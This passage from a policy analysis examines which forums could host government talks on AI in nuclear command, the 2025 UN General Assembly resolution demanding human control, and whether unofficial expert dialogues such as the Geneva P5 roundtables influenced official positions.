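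Unofficial groups have been slower to bring Russians back. Some Russians may have attended SIPRI's workshop in September 2025, but SIPRI did not name the participants' countries. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Space Security and Stability* (2026) suggests that Russia, Britain and the United States organise a new dialogue on space, where early-warning satellites operate, but nobody from a Russian institute signed it. The presidents' promise in Shenzhen to discuss nuclear risks could help by giving Moscow experts some political cover to accept invitations, which they did not have in September 2022.

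## Which forum, and what have governments taken up?

Experts who want governments to discuss AI and nuclear weapons disagree about which governments should take part. A forum can reassure or restrain only the states in it, so the choice limits what any agreement could do. The table shows which forums include both sides of five rivalries that could plausibly lead to a nuclear crisis.

| Forum | Nuclear-armed members | US–Russia | US–China | India–Pakistan | India–China | US–North Korea |
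|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5 Process | 5 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| All nine nuclear-armed states | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regional talks among China, India and Pakistan | 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| UN General Assembly | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BRICS | 3 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

### Who should be in the room

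The P5 own well over 90% of the world's nuclear warheads and already coordinate on the Non-Proliferation Treaty through an official series of meetings, the P5 Process. The experts who met online in June 2024 called it the "obvious place" to discuss AI in nuclear command, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. In January 2022, the five also showed that they can agree on a text by issuing a joint statement on preventing nuclear war.

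The same experts said the five governments avoid the subject because they want to protect secrets and stay ahead of one another. Some governments also think the technology is immature, and some deny that there is any risk. The experts' advice on overcoming this reluctance was inconsistent. Many said AI could not be discussed apart from threats in cyberspace and space, but the summary also suggests that the five could achieve a joint declaration if they dealt with AI separately. Dealing with AI separately seems better for a declaration, because a government that dislikes a proposal on space could otherwise delay agreement on a sentence about human control.

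Daryl Kimball doubts that five-sided talks are the quickest route. In July 2026 remarks published by the Arms Control Association, he warned that talks among five states with such different forces and doctrines could become "a formula for further inaction". He wants Washington to begin separate talks with Moscow and with Beijing, whether or not the P5 also meet.

A P5 agreement would leave out India and Pakistan, which fought each other in May 2025, as well as Israel and North Korea. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has urged all states with nuclear weapons to agree that humans will make any decision to use them (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). A meeting of all nine would be difficult because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear weapon states, China avoids talks that might seem to recognise India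 as another, and Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons. The nine governments could avoid this problem by making the same promise separately.

Regional groups could deal with dangers that a global text would miss, such as a drone crossing the Indian–Pakistani border. Guterres encourages regional confidence-building measures too. But a regional group may exclude the state that one of its members fears most. Talks between India and Pakistan would leave out China, and talks among East Asian states would achieve little for Beijing without the United States.

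Chinese experts suggested two possible forums to SIPRI: BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Russia, China and India, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security body that includes those three and Pakistan. The Shanghai organisation is the better candidate because it grew out of agreements in 1996 and 1997 under which China, Russia and three Central Asian states limited their forces near their shared borders and exchanged information about them. However, American participants questioned the proposal, and neither body includes the United States. Chinese experts mainly fear that American software will find China's missiles, and no agreement inside either group would prevent that. Shared membership has also done little for relations between India and Pakistan. In June 2025 India refused to sign a joint statement of the Shanghai organisation's defence ministers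 because of a dispute over how the statement dealt with terrorism.

One argument for including countries without nuclear weapons is that they would also suffer in a nuclear war. They can also keep a subject on the agenda when the nuclear powers would rather drop it. At the UN General Assembly they can outvote the nuclear-armed states, but they can't make those states disclose anything. A forum that the nuclear-armed states boycott has even less leverage. Nearly 150 countries, counting signatories and observers, took part in the December 2026 conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, according to WSB Radio's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), but none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

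The June 2024 experts recommended learning from the UN's working groups on cyber security. In 2015 specialists from 20 countries, including all of the P5, agreed on eleven norms for behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly then called on every state to follow them. Governments could combine a small forum with a universal one in the same way for human control of nuclear decisions, with the P5 settling the wording and other states adopting it. This approach would work poorly for drones over Kashmir, which India and Pakistan could regulate without waiting for anyone else.

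### The General Assembly vote

Without waiting for the P5, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico, none of which has nuclear weapons, had introduced the draft in October (United Nations, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025).

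The final text of the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that "human control and oversight" be maintained over nuclear command, control and communications until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It urges nuclear weapon states to publish policies that confirm this and put it into practice, and to voluntarily inform relevant forums about them. It also puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session. The resolution isn't legally binding.

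No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The reasons in the table come from RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists no explanation from Israel or North Korea.

| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command |
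| France | Against | The same |
| United Kingdom | Against | The same |
| Russia | Against | Nuclear weapon states should discuss the subject first |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other P5 states' reasons |
| India | Abstained | Explained its vote, but RSIS gives no summary |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text ignored AI risks outside nuclear command, and differences in how states manage and disclose their systems |
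| Israel | Against | None listed |
| North Korea | Against | None listed |

The other three votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026).

Governments that had promised human control refused to vote for the General Assembly's resolution, but it asked for more than most of them had promised. Presidents Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the resolution covers the whole command system. It also makes the harder request that governments publish how they put the principle into practice.

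Some of the opposition was probably to the forum. The Assembly voted separately on the paragraph about returning to the subject in 2026, which passed by 104 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. Russia's objection was explicitly about who should talk first. France and Britain can't be opposed to the UN discussing military AI in general, because both co-sponsored a broader resolution on it that passed the same day by 167 votes to 5. Russia and the United States voted against that one too. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation said the broader resolution risked creating "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology.

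The Western complaint about AI's benefits has some basis, since the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament and its verification, not for better early warning. Pakistan's complaint is more substantial. Its experts fear Indian surveillance and precise conventional strikes, which a resolution about command systems would not address.

India's abstention left its options open. The Indian analysts Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat, writing for ORF, see little sign that India will automate nuclear command in the next few years. But they think it must avoid "doctrinal rigidity" while its rivals adopt AI.

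Some supporters also had reservations. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft in early November. Zimbabwe (2025) then explained that it had voted in favour "not as a license for any use" of nuclear weapons. Officials of some other non-nuclear states worry that such rules could legitimise nuclear use.

### The treaty review and the REAIM summit

The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the P5 a chance to discuss AI, first among themselves and then with the treaty's other parties. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, P5 experts at their December 2023 roundtable in Geneva had recommended that the conference hold a special session on AI and nuclear weapons. The conference was the third in a row to end without consensus, so it produced no common position on AI.

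Kimball says the P5 weakened the final draft by removing passages that would have committed them to disarmament negotiations, or even to urgent discussions, and leaving a vague call for "constructive dialogue". The American delegation said it had proposed multilateral talks on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. AI was not one of the announced subjects, though it might have come up under risk reduction.

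The most useful statements on AI came from individual governments. Russia and the United States each used their national report to the conference to describe the human role in nuclear decisions. A national report is easier to produce than a joint text because no other government has to approve it. The two governments can also use different words without having to explain the difference to each other.

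REAIM, the summit series on military AI, moved away from nuclear weapons. Its third summit, postponed from September 2025, met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The outcome document omitted the 2024 blueprint's clause on nuclear weapons. The document's general advice on human judgement would apply to nuclear command, but a government could endorse that advice without saying anything about its nuclear forces. Kimball says the series has done important work but lacks American, Russian and Chinese support, and covers so much that nuclear questions get little attention.

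The UN's discussions on military AI have not filled the gap. Under the broader December 2025 resolution, governments planned three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to experts and companies as well as states. Kimball calls the exchanges "inconclusive".

### How to recognise influence

A government text may resemble an expert's proposal without drawing on it. To make a good case for influence, a convenor would need a dated recommendation, a known route by which it reached officials, and a later official text that adopts it. There should also be no simpler explanation for that text.

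At the December 2026 conference on banning nuclear weapons, Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had affected the nuclear powers. She pointed to an inquiry that Britain had opened the week before into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and to a French law that widened compensation for victims of French tests. The timing fits, but a parliament takes longer than a week to prepare a law, and test veterans in both countries had campaigned for decades. Those campaigns are a simpler explanation, though the conference might have affected when the governments acted.

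A government's adoption of an idea is weaker evidence that a dialogue influenced it when the idea is ordinary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer sees a 50% chance that a dialogue influenced a government. If the government would endorse human control 90% of the time with that influence and 80% without it, an endorsement raises the estimate only to 53%. Adoption of a rare proposal, such as a ban on unannounced software updates, would be much better evidence. If the government would adopt the ban 20% of the time with the influence and 2% without it, adoption would raise the estimate from 50% to 91%.

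### Three proposals, three years later

The Normandy P5 Initiative in Geneva is the easiest dialogue to test for influence on governments because its convenors published dated recommendations and spoke to officials. In July 2023 they recommended ten measures to the P5 governments, after consulting the five countries' ambassadors and asking 24 experts to comment on drafts. The list, the Strategic Foresight Group's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Measures* (2023), includes technical talks among the P5 on AI in nuclear command and an agreement to keep a human in the loop. The convenors wanted to put the ideas "on the radar" of policymakers and did not assume that governments or other experts would accept them.

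In December 2023 the experts clearly recommended **a joint P5 declaration on human control**, which the UN Security Council would then endorse. The route is plausible, but the five states had failed to agree on a declaration by June 2024, and none is on record in late 2026. They have endorsed human control only separately or in smaller groups.

Those smaller statements are weak evidence for the Initiative's influence. France, Britain and the United States made their promise in July 2022, two months before the first roundtable. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar statement. His appeal is a simpler explanation for the wording Biden and Xi agreed on that November. The Geneva experts welcomed the Biden–Xi statement the following month. Officials seem to have been ahead of the experts on this, and the convenors' 2023 list cites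 a government working paper.

Russia's 2026 report is a better candidate. It appeared after Russian experts had attended three of the roundtables and the convenors had consulted a Russian ambassador. But five months before the report, the UN resolution had urged nuclear weapon states to publish such policies. Russia voted against that resolution, then did part of what it called for. Moscow describes its position as long-standing and may have written it down only because the treaty review called for a national report. No public evidence distinguishes between these explanations.

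Another recommendation from December 2023 was to put **AI on the agenda of the P5 Process**, starting at working level, where officials from the five states were already meeting. In June 2024, the experts were still writing about what should happen if talks on AI started. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that the nuclear weapon states had failed to hold sustained discussions on putting human control into practice. Officials may have raised AI privately in the P5 Process, but there is no public sign that it is a regular item.

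**AI terms in the P5 glossary** should have been the easiest of the three, because the five would only be extending the joint glossary of nuclear terms they published in 2015, after work led by China. In December 2023 the experts recommended discussing AI terminology, and a year later they recommended adding AI terms to the glossary. There is no public evidence that the five have added any. Adding them would be moderately good evidence of the experts' influence, since the request is fairly specific, although officials discussing AI would soon notice on their own that they needed shared definitions.

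A fourth idea from Geneva was a channel for reporting AI malfunctions. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) describes a partly similar proposal from September 2026, for an American–Chinese alert system for AI safety problems that could threaten national security. But the need for such a warning is obvious enough that officials could have thought of the idea themselves.

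### Whether the dialogues shaped the UN resolution

The UN resolution probably developed separately from the Geneva roundtables. None of its sponsors had nuclear weapons, whereas the roundtables brought together experts from the P5, who addressed their advice to P5 governments. The experts wanted the P5 to reach an agreement first and the Security Council to endorse it. The resolution's sponsors instead used the General Assembly, where the P5 have no veto. They cited official statements by China, the United States, France and Britain but did not mention any unofficial dialogue.

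The resolution uses ideas that experts had discussed for years. Its preamble mentions shorter decision times, automation bias and flawed training data. Experts had raised time pressure and automation bias with SIPRI in Beijing in 2018, but by 2025 both ideas were also in academic articles, UN speeches and newspapers, so a diplomat drafting the text could have found them in many places. Experts as a group very likely influenced the resolution, but that influence would be hard to trace to one meeting.

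There are documented cases of expert ideas reaching the UN and the European Union. Guterres drew on 49 submissions for his 2025 report on military AI, 18 of them from contributors other than governments. Alice Saltini notes that she wrote her February 2025 brief on AI in nuclear decisions for a seminar of an EU consortium on non-proliferation, and that the European Leadership Network republished it with permission from the EU's diplomatic service. These links are better documented than most links between closed roundtables and defence ministries, but the UN and the EU have no nuclear weapons of their own.

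### Knowledge and contacts for later

Supporters of unofficial dialogue can reply that it is too soon to judge the meetings by this test. In their view, the meetings teach people about an unfamiliar technology and introduce experts who may need one another years later. The June 2024 participants wanted officials to become more technically literate and AI specialists to understand the legal and political issues. This learning might not appear in official documents.

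Pugwash has a precedent for such a delay. At its 1964 conference in India, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued to sceptical Soviet colleagues that defences against ballistic missiles would speed up the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union limited those defences by treaty in 1972. Historians have traced how Soviet scientists took up the argument at home, though the cost of the defences and doubts about whether they would work also help to explain the treaty. It may be too early to look for a similar effect eight years after the first SIPRI workshop on AI.

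The P5 governments apparently see some value in this kind of work. All five helped fund a centre on AI, peace and security that UNIDIR opened in the summer of 2026, and the centre launched a forum on military AI that October. Russia and the United States contributed funding after voting against the UN's own exchanges on the subject. They may prefer a research institute's forum because its participants cannot pass resolutions.

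Critics answer that the claim about knowledge and contacts is hard to disprove. If a government adopts an idea, supporters can credit the dialogue, and if it doesn't, they can say the contacts will be useful later. They could defend a series of meetings that achieved nothing in the same way. The example from 1964 doesn't settle this, because people remember the meetings that preceded a treaty and forget the many that didn't.

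Convenors could make the claim easier to test by saying in advance what they expect. Before and after a series of meetings, they could ask participants which foreign experts they would feel able to call in a crisis, then ask three years later whether they had done so. They could also count how many participants took government jobs and interview them about whether they had used anything they learned. To find out whether the meetings made a difference, convenors would need to compare participants with similar experts who were not invited, since an ambitious nuclear specialist may acquire foreign contacts and a government job anyway. They could do all this without publishing what anyone said in the meetings.
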